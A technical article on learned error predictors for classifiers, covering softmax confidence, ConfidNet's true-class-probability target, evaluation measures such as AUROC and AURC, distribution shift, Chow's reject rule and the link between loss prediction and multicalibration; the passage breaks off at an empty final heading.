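# Learned error predictors: models trained to forecast another model's mistakes

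## Error predictors and how their forecasts are scored

An error predictor is a model that estimates whether another model's answer is wrong. Suppose a hospital runs a neural network that takes a scan as input and outputs one of a dozen diagnoses. A second model scores each diagnosis for how far the staff can rely on it. If the score clears a cut-off, the diagnosis goes out; if it doesn't, the scan goes to a doctor. The fallback need not be a person. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, also mention a back-up system with other sensors, or simply an alarm. (Doctors make mistakes too, and deferral rules take that into account.)

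The diagnosing network is the *base model*, the trained model whose mistakes the hospital wants to forecast. The *error predictor* is an auxiliary model, trained or computed from labelled data, that scores how likely the base model's output is to be wrong. Its target is the *failure label*, which is 1 if the base model's output on an input is wrong and 0 if it is right. The failure label is unknown at the moment of use because determining it requires the correct diagnosis, so it exists only for cases that someone has labelled. Most predictors output a confidence score g(x), which is high where the output is probably right. The output on input x is then released if g(x) ≥ τ, where τ is the cut-off, and withheld otherwise.

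A baseline for any such predictor is *softmax confidence*, which can be computed from the base model's own output. A classifier's last layer produces one real number per class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. If the raw numbers are z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all K classes. Softmax confidence is the highest of these probabilities, which is the probability of the class the model outputs (papers abbreviate it MCP, MSR or MSP). Because of the exponential, small changes in the raw numbers can change the confidence substantially: with two classes and raw numbers of 2 and 0, the confidence is 88%; with 4 and 0, it is 98%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST,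 a dataset of handwritten digits, and the network's average confidence in the digit it predicted was 91%.

Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, computes a confidence score from repeated runs of the same network. Dropout switches off a random subset of the network's units at each training step, and engineers ordinarily disable it after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, passes one input through the network many times and averages the softmax outputs. The confidence score can be the highest probability in that average or a measure of how spread out the outputs are. Averaging sometimes changes which class has the highest probability, so the method can alter the base model's answers as well as score them.

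### Ranking, calibration and unusual inputs

The hospital's cut-off rule depends on ranking, meaning that right diagnoses should score above wrong ones, whatever the actual values. Calibration is a separate property. A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the outputs it scores at 0.8 are right. A predictor can have either property without the other. If the base model is right 80% of the time, a predictor that outputs 0.8 for every scan is perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking. A predictor that outputs 0.52 for every right diagnosis and 0.51 for every wrong one ranks them perfectly, but neither number is accurate as a probability.

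Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that selecting outputs by a cut-off requires only a good ranking, not calibrated scores. Staff using a diagnostic model can take a set of labelled cases, find the cut-off τ at which no more than 5% of the released diagnoses are wrong, and use that τ from then on. The 5% limit holds for new cases that resemble the labelled ones, but guarantees of this sort began to fail when the researchers degraded the images. Calibration matters when a person reads the score itself and has to decide how much to trust a "70%".

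A third task is out-of-distribution detection, the detection of unusual inputs. Its target is an outlier label, equal to 1 if the input comes from a different source than the training data. This label does not depend on the base model, which causes much confusion because many papers present outlier detection as a way to catch errors.

Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the difference between outlier labels and failure labels with a classifier trained to tell apes from bears. Given a picture of an ape whose breed was missing from the training set, the classifier may well still output "ape", in which case the failure label is 0. If it outputs "ape" for an ordinary bear, like those that fill the training set, the failure label is 1. A detector that flags the unfamiliar ape but not the ordinary bear is correct on the outlier label, but as an error predictor it is wrong both times. Whether the ape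 counts as an outlier is also debatable, because someone has to decide how much variety among apes is normal. The failure label doesn't require that decision, at least where the correct class is clear.

### The measures

The table lists five outputs, from most to least trusted, to show how the common measures work. *Coverage* is the share of outputs accepted after the least trusted are withheld.

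| Confidence score | Base model's output | Coverage if this is the last output accepted | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | 20% | 0 |
| 0.8 | right | 40% | 0 |
| 0.7 | wrong | 60% | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | right | 80% | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | wrong | 100% | 2/5 |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose there are three correct outputs and two wrong ones, which make six pairs of one correct and one wrong output. If the only pair in the wrong order is a correct output scored 0.6 and a wrong one scored 0.7, AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots the share of correct outputs accepted (the true positive rate) against the share of wrong outputs accepted (the false positive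 rate) as the confidence cut-off for acceptance changes.

The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate is a single point on the same curve. It is the share of wrong outputs that pass when the cut-off is just low enough for 95% of the right outputs to pass. In the example, all three right outputs have to pass, so the cut-off drops to 0.6 and lets through one of the two errors, which gives 50%. What the figure measures depends on how the data are labelled. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reported a fall from 34.7% to 4.3% in the share of unfamiliar images that passed, not the share of errors.

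The same caution applies to AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel used softmax confidence for both tasks on a part-of-speech tagger trained on text from the *Wall Street Journal*. It separated right tags from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.96, but newspaper words from weblog words with an AUROC of only 0.61. They note that the weblogs were unusually close to the training text, but an error predictor doesn't need to tell the two apart if the tags are correct.

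The main measure in Corbière and colleagues' work is AUPR-Error, which measures how well a predictor's scores pick out errors. It is computed by flagging outputs in order, starting with the least trusted. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, recall is the share of all errors flagged so far, and AUPR-Error is the area under the curve of precision against recall. In the example, the output at 0.4 is wrong, so precision starts at 1. Reaching the other error means flagging three outputs, two of which are wrong, so precision there is 2/3. The average of the two is 5/6, which equals the AUROC by coincidence. On a large sample, random scores would get an AUPR-Error equal to the base model's error rate, so values from different data sets are hard to compare. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, the AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 0.97 on MNIST to 0.87 on CIFAR-100, a harder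 set of photographs in 100 classes, while AUPR-Error rose from 0.48 to 0.62. AUPR-Error rose even though the ranking was worse, because the base model was wrong on 21% of the photographs but only 1.7% of the digits, and errors are easier to find when there are more of them.

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the error rate among accepted outputs averaged over all levels of coverage. Lower is better. For the five outputs in the table, it is about 0.197, the average of the last column. If the two errors were at the bottom of the list, it would be 0.13, the best any predictor could do with this base model. Random scores would give 0.4 on average, the base model's overall error rate. Jaeger and colleagues instead join the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives 0.157 for these five outputs, but the difference nearly disappears over thousands of outputs.

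### When a method also changes the base model

Some methods retrain the base model along with the predictor, and others, like Monte Carlo dropout, change the base model's answers at inference. Each method then has a different set of errors to detect, so AUROC can be higher for the worse method.

Suppose a new training method leaves the five confidence scores unchanged but damages the base model, so that the fourth output, which was right, is now wrong. The right outputs now score 0.9 and 0.8, and the wrong ones 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. Every right output scores higher than every wrong one, so AUROC rises from 0.83 to 1, even though the base model's error rate has risen from two in five to three in five. AURC worsens from 0.197 to 0.287, because the extra error enters the accepted set at some level of coverage however well the predictor ranks it.

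AUROC and AURC can disagree about which of two systems is better. Jaeger and colleagues compared a trained error predictor with Monte Carlo dropout on two standard sets of photographs. They confirmed that the predictor had the better AUROC, as its inventors had reported. But dropout had also made the classifier itself more accurate, and it had the better AURC. In a case like this, a hospital trying to limit wrong diagnoses would choose the worse system if it relied on AUROC.

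They recommend AURC as the primary measure for this reason, which makes sense when the methods being compared modify the base model. But AURC mixes the base model's accuracy with the quality of the ranking, so a very accurate base model can get a low AURC even with a mediocre predictor. If AURC rises when the data change, one cannot tell from AURC alone whether the base model makes more errors or the predictor ranks them less well. AUROC is a fair comparison when the base model is frozen and several predictors forecast the same errors on the same data.

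### Kinds of distribution shift

*In-distribution data* come from the same source as the base model's training data. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on. Jaeger and colleagues classify these shifts by how they affect the correct answer.

Corruption shift degrades the inputs, as when a scan is blurred or noisy but the patient has the same disease. Sub-class shift brings unseen varieties of known classes, such as an ape of an unfamiliar breed. The definition also covers a change of setting, such as scans from another clinic's machine. New-class shift brings inputs from classes that the base model has no label for. For a classifier of apes and bears, these could be similar-looking animals, such as meerkats, or unrelated images, such as house numbers.

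The type of distribution shift matters for an error predictor. Under corruption and sub-class shift, the base model still gets some inputs right, and the predictor has to separate them from the ones it gets wrong. Under new-class shift, every output on the new inputs is wrong, so the failure and outlier labels coincide for those inputs and the predictor only has to detect that they are unfamiliar. A method can do this well but still be poor at separating correct outputs from incorrect ones. Jaeger and colleagues found that research on outlier detection tested its methods only on new classes, while research on error detection used almost entirely in-distribution data. When they ran methods from both fields on all the shifts, none beat softmax confidence across the whole range.

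### Origins

The idea is older than modern deep networks. Speech-recognition researchers were already using it widely when Gandrabur and Foster (2003), in *Confidence Estimation for Translation Prediction*, applied it to a tool that suggested the next few words to a human translator. Ueffing and Ney (2007), in *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, call this the first such work in statistical machine translation. Gandrabur and Foster trained a small neural network on the translation model's successes and failures on new text, using the model's own probability and various signs of difficulty as inputs. At a cut-off that kept 80% of the correct suggestions, the network rejected 77% of the wrong ones, compared with 66% using the translation model's probability alone. The gain was only about one percentage point for two other translation models, whose probabilities were better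 to begin with. Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2004), in *Confidence estimation for machine translation*, extended the work to whole sentences as well as single words, and had to propose several definitions of a correct translation in order to define an error. For deep classifiers, the standard reference is Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), who tested softmax confidence on images, text and speech and proposed it as a baseline. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and still described their baseline as hard to surpass.

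## Regressing the probability the model gave to the true class

Softmax confidence is the largest probability the base model gave to any class, whether or not that class is correct, so many errors score high. The *true-class probability* (TCP) is the probability the model gave to the correct class. It equals softmax confidence when the model is right and is lower, often close to zero, when the model is wrong. But TCP, like the failure label, can be computed only where the correct class is known, so Corbière and colleagues trained a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate it.

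### How ConfidNet works

Training starts from a finished classifier with all its weights frozen, so its answers cannot change. Each labelled image passes through the classifier, which produces the activations of its penultimate layer (the last layer before the class scores) and then the softmax probabilities. The label picks out one of those probabilities as the TCP. ConfidNet takes the penultimate activations as input and passes them through five dense layers, in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before. A final sigmoid function squeezes the result into a score c(x) between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between score and target, averaged over the N training images:

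L = (1/N) Σ (c(xᵢ) − TCPᵢ)²

Corbière and colleagues used the classifier's own training images for this, since held-out images mostly gave worse results.

In the next stage they copied the encoder, the layers that turn an image into the penultimate activations, for use only in the error predictor. Training adjusts this copy together with the dense layers, using the same loss, while the original encoder continues to produce the classifier's answers. They switched dropout off for this stage because the random noise could pull the copy too far from its starting weights, and fine-tuning with dropout on brought no improvement. In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Corbière (2022) reports training the dense layers for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, then the whole predictor for a very few epochs at 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷. Fine-tuning adds computation at prediction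 time because every new image has to go through both encoders.

### What TCP guarantees

With K classes, the base model's output is right if the TCP is above 1/2 and wrong if it is below 1/K. If the correct class has more than half of the probability, every other class has less than half, so the correct class has the highest probability. The K probabilities add up to 1, so the highest is at least 1/K. If the correct class has less than 1/K, another class has the highest probability, and the base model outputs that class.

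When TCP is between 1/K and 1/2, it doesn't determine whether the base model's prediction is correct. With classes A, B and C, if the model outputs (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) and the correct class is B, it wrongly predicts A, and TCP is 0.40. If it outputs (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and the correct class is A, its prediction is right, but TCP is again 0.40. This ambiguous range disappears with two classes, since 1/K is then 1/2, and runs from 0.01 to 0.5 with 100 classes.

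In practice, Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between the true class probability (TCP) of right and wrong outputs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They suggest that this is because modern networks are overconfident and put nearly all the probability on one class. Their histograms show TCP separating right outputs from wrong ones far better than softmax confidence does. The comparison favors TCP, though, because TCP is computed from the true labels. It would be an excellent score if those labels were known, but the histograms don't show how well a network can estimate it from the image.

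A normalised variant divides the true class probability (TCP) by the softmax confidence, so every right output has a target of exactly 1 and every wrong one a target below 1. If the model gives 0.45 to the wrong class it picks and 0.40 to the true class, the target is 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89. This separates right from wrong outputs more strictly than plain TCP does, but a close error has nearly the same target as a right answer, and the network has to map all right outputs, easy and hard, to a single value. On CIFAR-10 the variant reached an AUPR-Error of 48.78%, against 49.94% for plain TCP. It did better than plain TCP on CamVid, 51.35% against 50.51%. CamVid is a set of street scenes in which the model labels every pixel and errors are plentiful.

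### What the regression learns

ConfidNet cannot output the TCP of an individual image, because that depends on a label it doesn't see. What it converges to follows from a standard property of squared error: the best single prediction for a varying target is the target's average. (The derivation is this text's own, not Corbière and colleagues'.)

Take a large group of inputs that give ConfidNet the same activations but have different correct classes. The base model's probabilities p₁ to p_K are then the same for the whole group. Let q_k be the share of the group whose correct class is k. TCP equals p_k for that share, so with enough data and a flexible enough network, the score converges to the expected TCP:

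c*(x) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q_K p_K

If the base model's probabilities are exact, q_k equals p_k for every class and the score becomes the sum of squared probabilities, p₁² + … + p_K². This differs from the chance that the output is right, which is the largest p_k, or softmax confidence.

The sum of squares and the base model's chance of being right can rank inputs in opposite orders. For an output of (0.60, 0.40, 0), the sum of squares is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and the base model has a 60% chance of being right. For (0.62, 0.19, 0.19), the sum is lower, at about 0.457, but the chance of being right is higher, at 62%. A perfectly trained ConfidNet would therefore rank these two inputs in the wrong order. The sum is larger when the leftover probability is all on one other class than when it is spread over several, but the spread doesn't affect the chance of being right. With only two classes, the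 leftover probability is always on one class, so the reversal can't happen.

*DOCTOR* (2021), a method that scores outputs without training an auxiliary network, deliberately uses the same sum of squares. If the probabilities are exact and their squares sum to g, the chance of being right lies between g and √g. That range is wide at g = 0.52, from 0.52 to 0.72, but narrow at g = 0.95, from 0.95 to 0.975. Serious misordering is therefore confined to inputs on which the base model is already unsure.

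Overconfidence shrinks the problem further. Suppose the base model outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) on a group of inputs where the three classes are correct 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. The expected TCP is 0.686 + 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.689, very close to the true 70% chance of being right. When one probability is near 1, the other terms add little, so regressing TCP is nearly the same as estimating the chance of being right.

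Corbière and colleagues object to entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, because it doesn't depend on which class has which probability. It gives the same score to a correct output of (0.65, 0.35) and an incorrect one of (0.35, 0.65). The sum of squares in the derivation above also gives both outputs the same score. If the base model's probabilities were exact, a perfect ConfidNet would therefore score them the same too, so any advantage it has over entropy must come from inputs where those probabilities are inaccurate.

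An alternative to TCP is to train on the failure label itself with binary cross-entropy. Let r be the chance that the base model is right on a group of inputs with the same activations. The expected loss for a score c is −r log c − (1 − r) log(1 − c). Its derivative is zero at c = r, so the optimal score is r. No score computed from the same activations can rank right outputs above wrong ones better than r does. r is also calibrated, while expected TCP generally is not. In the example with exact probabilities, ConfidNet would output 0.52 for answers that are right 60% of the time.

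ConfidNet's scores are not always well calibrated, although they are sometimes described as calibrated, as in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), which still includes ConfidNet among its training methods. In his thesis, Corbière measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the gap was 22.4 percentage points for softmax confidence, 15.6 for ConfidNet and 5.2 with temperature scaling, which divides all the raw class scores by one fitted number. On MNIST, ConfidNet was slightly worse calibrated than softmax confidence. Corbière recommends dedicated methods where calibration is the aim.

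### Results against softmax confidence and dropout

The 2019 paper compared ConfidNet with softmax confidence and Monte Carlo dropout, using the entropy of the averaged probabilities as the dropout score. The table gives AUPR-Error in percent, where higher is better.

| Data | Base model | Softmax confidence | Monte Carlo dropout | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | perceptron with one hidden layer | 37.70 | 38.22 | 57.37 |
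| MNIST (digits) | small convolutional network | 35.05 | 38.50 | 45.89 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | small convolutional network | 48.18 | 43.87 | 50.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 45.36 | 46.40 | 49.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 71.99 | 72.59 | 73.68 |
| CamVid (street scenes) | SegNet | 48.53 | 49.35 | 50.51 |

ConfidNet comes first in every row, but its gain is large only for the perceptron. With VGG-16, a much bigger convolutional network, it leads softmax confidence by two to five points. The AUROC differences are smaller still. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet scored 92.12%, dropout 92.08% and softmax confidence 91.53%. A hospital might care more about how many errors are accepted. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of correct outputs on CIFAR-10, ConfidNet also accepted 45% of the errors, compared with 47.5% for softmax confidence.

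Individual cases show the same partial success. ConfidNet gave one misread house number a score of 0.45, below the softmax confidence of 0.60, and gave a correctly read one 0.89, above the softmax confidence of 0.82. But when the classifier mistook a blurry 3 for a 9 with a confidence of 0.93, ConfidNet still gave the prediction a score of 0.74.

The 2019 table gives one figure per method and no spread. In *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, a 2020 extension of the original paper, Corbière, Thome and colleagues averaged the image-classification results over five runs, and some figures changed considerably. Softmax confidence on the MNIST perceptron rose from 37.70% to 47.25%, which cut ConfidNet's lead from about 20 points to 12. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet still led by 53.72% to 48.37%, with spreads well under a point.

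The extension also reports AURC, where lower is better. On CIFAR-100, Monte Carlo dropout had a better AURC than ConfidNet (0.101 versus 0.108), even though ConfidNet had the better AUROC and AUPR-Error. Jaeger and colleagues later found the same kind of reversal.

Fine-tuning the copy of the encoder contributes more to the gain on some datasets than on others. In the five-run results for the MNIST perceptron, the dense layers alone produced most of the gain. On CIFAR-100, the dense layers alone reached 71.30%, the same score as softmax confidence, and fine-tuning produced the whole improvement to 73.55%.

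Fine-tuning amounts to running a second network, and any second network might do as well. Corbière compared ConfidNet with the softmax confidence of two averaged classifiers, which take about as much compute to run. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet had the higher AUPR-Error, 54.00% against 48.81%, but the AUROC figures were nearly level at 92.39% and 92.26%. Averaging two classifiers can change their predictions, so the two methods were not necessarily forecasting the same errors. AUPR-Error also depends on the number of errors, so the AUROC comparison is probably fairer.

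### TCP against the failure label

In the 2019 experiments, the TCP target detected errors better than cross-entropy on the failure label, although in theory cross-entropy should do better because its optimum is the probability that the model is right. The TCP target gave an AUPR-Error of 49.94% on CIFAR-10 and 50.51% on CamVid, compared with 47.95% and 48.96% for cross-entropy. Focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that gives more weight to hard examples, scored 47.76% on CIFAR-10, and a loss that directly penalised wrongly ordered pairs scored lowest, at 44.04%.

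Corbière and colleagues attribute the advantage to TCP being more informative per example. The failure label treats all right answers alike, whereas TCP distinguishes a right answer given a probability of 0.99 from one given 0.55. An accurate classifier makes very few errors to learn from, and right answers that were nearly wrong can partly make up for that. This could make TCP the better training target, at least while errors are scarce, even though the failure label matches the goal more directly. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The extension repeats the 2019 loss figures for CIFAR-10 instead of averaging new runs, and the two-point advantage there is smaller than the change in ConfidNet's own score on that dataset between the two papers. On SVHN the advantage was only 0.7 points. The comparison also changes the target and the loss function at once. Squared error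 on the failure label would have isolated the effect of the target, since its optimum is also the probability of being right.

### Later uses of the target

The 2020 extension used ConfidNet in ConDA, a method for adapting a model that labels street scenes from computer-game images to unlabeled photographs. The model labels the photographs, and a new model then trains on those labels. To keep out wrong labels, ConDA uses only the pixels with a high confidence score. It adds a confidence network that uses several image scales, and a training term that pushes the confidence maps for photographs to resemble those for game images. The final model reached a mean overlap with the correct regions of 49.9%, compared with 48.6% for the best earlier method in the comparison. Plain ConfidNet gave 47.6%. Adding only the extra image scales raised this to 48.5%, and adding only the training term raised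 it to 49.0%.

The target is still in use. *PPGF* (2025), a method for forecasting time series, trains a ConfidNet on TCP with squared error to correct the probabilities of a classifier inside the forecasting system. Among recent work, *TCP_α* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines the target itself most closely. It trains small error predictors with different targets on top of a frozen classifier that identifies which of 12 ragas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music, a 30-second recording belongs to. The classifier makes about one error for every eight right answers.

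Plain TCP regression had an AUPR-Error of 25.35%, half the 50.59% of softmax confidence, although its AUROC was slightly higher. Training on batches with 20 errors among 64 examples, and reweighting the examples by class, raised the AUPR-Error to 83.13% with the same target. The choice of target evidently matters little if the network rarely trains on errors.

Their own target starts from the normalised variant and enlarges the denominator for errors only. A right output still gets 1. A wrong one gets

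TCP / (softmax confidence + TCP + α)

where α is zero or more. Softmax confidence exceeds TCP on every error, so even with α = 0 the target stays below 1/2, and a larger α pushes it lower. For the wrong output (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) with B correct, the normalised variant gives 0.89, and the new target gives 0.47 with α = 0 and 0.34 with α = 1/3. With the error-rich batches and α = 1/K, the AUPR-Error rose to 95.96%.

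Singh and colleagues conclude that graded targets carry more information than bare failure labels, since cross-entropy on those labels scored only 25.92%, but their other results make this doubtful. As α grows, the targets for errors shrink towards 0 and the scheme approaches squared error on right-or-wrong labels. At α = 5, every error's target is below 0.09, so the targets are barely graded, yet the AUPR-Error was still 90.40%. The cross-entropy predictor apparently trained without the error-rich batches, which would explain most of the difference.

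On another task, detecting vocal ornaments moment by moment, cross-entropy beat plain TCP by 81.58% to 76.62%. The base model was wrong on nearly a third of the moments, so this result fits Corbière and colleagues' guess that TCP helps mainly when errors are rare. Their CamVid result doesn't fit that guess, because TCP did better there even though errors were plentiful.

All of these scores come from data similar to the predictor's training data. When Singh and colleagues applied their best raga predictor to a separately collected set of recordings, its AUROC dropped from 99.5% to 62.6%, below the 80.6% for softmax confidence.

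## When a separate predictor can beat the model's own confidence

ConfidNet mostly beat softmax confidence by only a few points, and in one idealised case no error predictor could beat softmax confidence. Suppose the base model's probabilities are exact, meaning that among all cases with input x, the share in each class equals the probability the model gives that class. Softmax confidence is then exactly the chance that the output is right.

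No ranking does better than one based on each output's chance of being right. Suppose a hospital releases a diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right and withholds an equally common one with an 80% chance. Swapping the two leaves coverage unchanged and lowers the error rate among released diagnoses. Such swaps remain possible unless the hospital releases diagnoses in order of their chance of being right, highest first. An error predictor that sees the same input can at best reproduce this order.

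Chow's rule is to release an output if its chance of being wrong is below ε, where ε is the penalty for rejecting an output, a wrong output has a penalty of 1 and a right one has none. With these penalties, the expected penalty for releasing an output equals its chance of being wrong. If the penalty for a doctor's review is a tenth of the penalty for a wrong diagnosis, the hospital should release only diagnoses that are more than 90% likely to be right. Chow (1957) looked for the character-recognition system with the lowest expected penalty, or the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the optimum rejection rule and how errors and rejections trade off under it.

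Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that the same ranking is optimal whether the hospital caps the error rate and maximises coverage or fixes coverage and minimises the error rate. Their result holds for any fixed base model, however poor. The best rule releases the outputs least likely to be wrong, but with a poor base model that likelihood may be only weakly related to softmax confidence. An error predictor can therefore beat softmax confidence only where softmax confidence ranks outputs differently from their true chances of being right.

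Poor calibration alone doesn't change how a model's confidence ranks its outputs. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) simulated 10,000 outputs and scored them first by their exact chances of being right, then by inflated values that kept the same order but were never below 0.9. The AUROC was 0.82 both times. Even the exact chances didn't give a perfect AUROC, because an output with a 70% chance of being right is still wrong 30% of the time.

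### Mistakes that rescaling cannot repair

Suppose the base model has a softmax confidence of 0.9 on every input, and the inputs come from two equally common groups. The model is right on 98% of the first group and 70% of the second. Its confidence is the same everywhere, so the AUROC is 0.5. Overall the model is right 84% of the time, so rescaling every 0.9 to 0.84 makes it perfectly calibrated but leaves the AUROC at 0.5.

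An error predictor that can tell the groups apart scores the first group higher. The first group contains 0.98/1.68, or 58.3%, of the right outputs, and the second contains 0.30/0.32, or 93.75%, of the wrong ones. A random right output therefore outscores a random wrong one with probability 0.583 × 0.9375, or about 0.547. The two tie if they come from the same group, which happens with probability 0.427. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.547 + 0.214, or about 0.76. At 50% coverage, the hospital would release only the first group, and the error rate among released outputs would be 2% instead of 16%.

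Calibration is a much weaker property than having exact probabilities, because outputs that are 84% correct on average can include groups with very different accuracy. Rescaling the confidences without changing their order cannot separate these groups.

Temperature scaling is a partial exception. With three or more classes, changing T, the number that divides the raw scores, can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with raw scores of (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. At T = 1 the confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, and at T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428. A pair can stay swapped once T has passed the temperature at which their confidences are equal, and a single T may be past that temperature for many pairs. Rabanser and Papernot's argument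 that swaps are very rare, because the two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures, therefore doesn't follow. For some networks, temperature changes the ranking a great deal.

An older remedy is to use a different cut-off for each class. *Chow's rule* assumes exact probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that it doesn't give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Class-specific thresholds do better. If the two groups above were two predicted classes, a cut-off of 0.85 for one and 0.95 for the other would release the reliable group and withhold the unreliable one. This method is a very small error predictor, with the predicted class as its only extra input.

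### What a second model can add

Usually nobody has labelled the groups, so the error predictor has to find them. The base model's last layer compresses hundreds of activations into one score per class, so two inputs can have the same scores but different activations. If the activations differ between the reliable and unreliable groups, a predictor that uses them can separate the groups even when the scores are the same. It can also learn from labels that weren't used to train the base model, which show where the model fails on new cases. A larger predictor working from the raw input may detect patterns that the base model missed.

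In all of these cases the base model has used its input imperfectly. A predictor with other inputs can do better than the model's own confidence even when the model's probabilities are exact, because Chow's argument covers only functions of the same input. Suppose an X-ray model is right 80% of the time on a certain kind of image, gives 80% as its confidence, and could not do better from the image alone. The patients' histories may still separate these cases into a group where the model is right 95% of the time and another where it is right 65% of the time. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital in this position. The hospital has little computing power and uses a model that someone else trained on pooled X-rays, but it has medical histories and doctors' observations that the developer never had.

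### Loss prediction and multicalibration

Gollakota and colleagues also worked out what it means for an auxiliary model to beat the base model's own estimate of its loss. A loss is a number that measures how bad an output is, and the failure label is the simplest example. Their theory is for two classes, labelled 0 and 1. Let p(x) be the base model's probability for label 1 and y the correct label, and suppose the model answers 1 when p(x) is above 1/2. Its own estimate of its chance of error, u(x), is then 1 minus softmax confidence. An error predictor supplies another estimate, v(x). With e for the failure label and E for the average over the data, the predictor's advantage is the amount by which it lowers the squared error:

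A = E[(e − u)²] − E[(e − v)²]

*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a fairness condition, requires a model to be calibrated within many overlapping subgroups as well as overall. Take a collection C of weighting functions c(x) with values between −1 and 1. The multicalibration error is the largest average gap between labels and probabilities that any of these weightings can find:

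M = max over c in C of |E[(y − p)c]|

A weighting of 1 for patients over 70 and 0 for everyone else tests whether the probabilities are right on average for that age group. If the weighting c may depend only on p(x), the condition reduces to ordinary calibration. If the base model in the two-group example always gives label 1 a probability of 0.9, the gap under a constant weighting is 0.06, and it disappears when the engineer rescales 0.9 to 0.84. Under a weighting of 1 on the first group and −1 on the second, the gap is 0.14 both before and after rescaling.

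The theorem links A and M. For a class F of error predictors,

½ · max A(v) over v in F ≤ M ≤ √(max A(v) over v in F′)

Here C contains one weighting for each predictor v in F, equal to v − u with its sign reversed wherever the base model answers 1. The larger class F′ contains the predictors in F and blends of the form (1 − β)u + βv, where β is between −1 and 1 and the blend's values are clipped to between 0 and 1.

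The proof is short. Write d for v − u, the correction that the error predictor makes to the base model's estimate. Since e − v = (e − u) − d, expanding the square gives

A = 2E[d(e − u)] − E[d²]

The last term can only lower A, so E[d(e − u)] is at least A/2. When the base model answers 0, e equals y and u equals p, so e − u is y − p. When it answers 1, e − u is −(y − p). Reversing the sign of d in the second case therefore gives a weighting under which the gap between labels and probabilities is at least A/2, which proves the left-hand inequality.

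For the right-hand one, we start from a correction d for which E[d(e − u)] equals some positive β. Adding all of d to u might overshoot, but the predictor u + βd has an advantage of 2β² − β²E[d²], which is at least β² because d lies between −1 and 1. Clipping the predictor to [0, 1] only brings it closer to the truth.

In the two-group example, u is 0.10 for every input, and the best predictor outputs 0.02 for one group and 0.30 for the other. The corrections are −0.08 and 0.20, and A, the average of their squares, is 0.0232. An engineer can use the same corrections to fix the model, raising its confidence to 0.98 in the first group and lowering it to 0.70 in the second. Softmax confidence would then have an AUROC of 0.76 by itself, and the error predictor would not improve on it.

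An auxiliary predictor that beats the base model's own estimate has found a fault that someone with the same information could repair. Failing to beat that estimate, however, doesn't show that the model is well calibrated. With squared loss, (y − p)², a model that outputs 1/2 for every input has a loss of exactly 1/4 whether the label is 0 or 1, so no predictor can improve on the model's own estimate of its loss, however badly calibrated the model is. Gollakota and colleagues suggest auditing a model with several losses that miss different faults.

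They tested the link on two tables of bank data, one on credit-card defaults and one on a marketing campaign. The base models ranged from naive Bayes to small neural networks, and four kinds of regression model predicted their squared loss. The advantage was larger where the worst-calibrated subgroup had a larger calibration error. The advantage was negligible, even within individual subgroups, for logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were already well calibrated.

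The advantage is an average over all inputs, so it is a poor guide at low coverage. Rabanser and Papernot claim that, at every coverage, ranking inputs in the wrong order lowers accuracy by at most √(2A), where A is the best achievable advantage. Their proof omits a factor of 1/coverage, and the claim fails at low coverage. Suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.84 on every input, but is always right on 1% of inputs and right on 84% of the rest. A perfect predictor has an advantage of 0.000256, so the claimed limit is about 2 percentage points. But a hospital that releases only the most trusted 1% of answers would have no errors with the predictor and an error rate of about 16% without it.

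### Repairing the model instead

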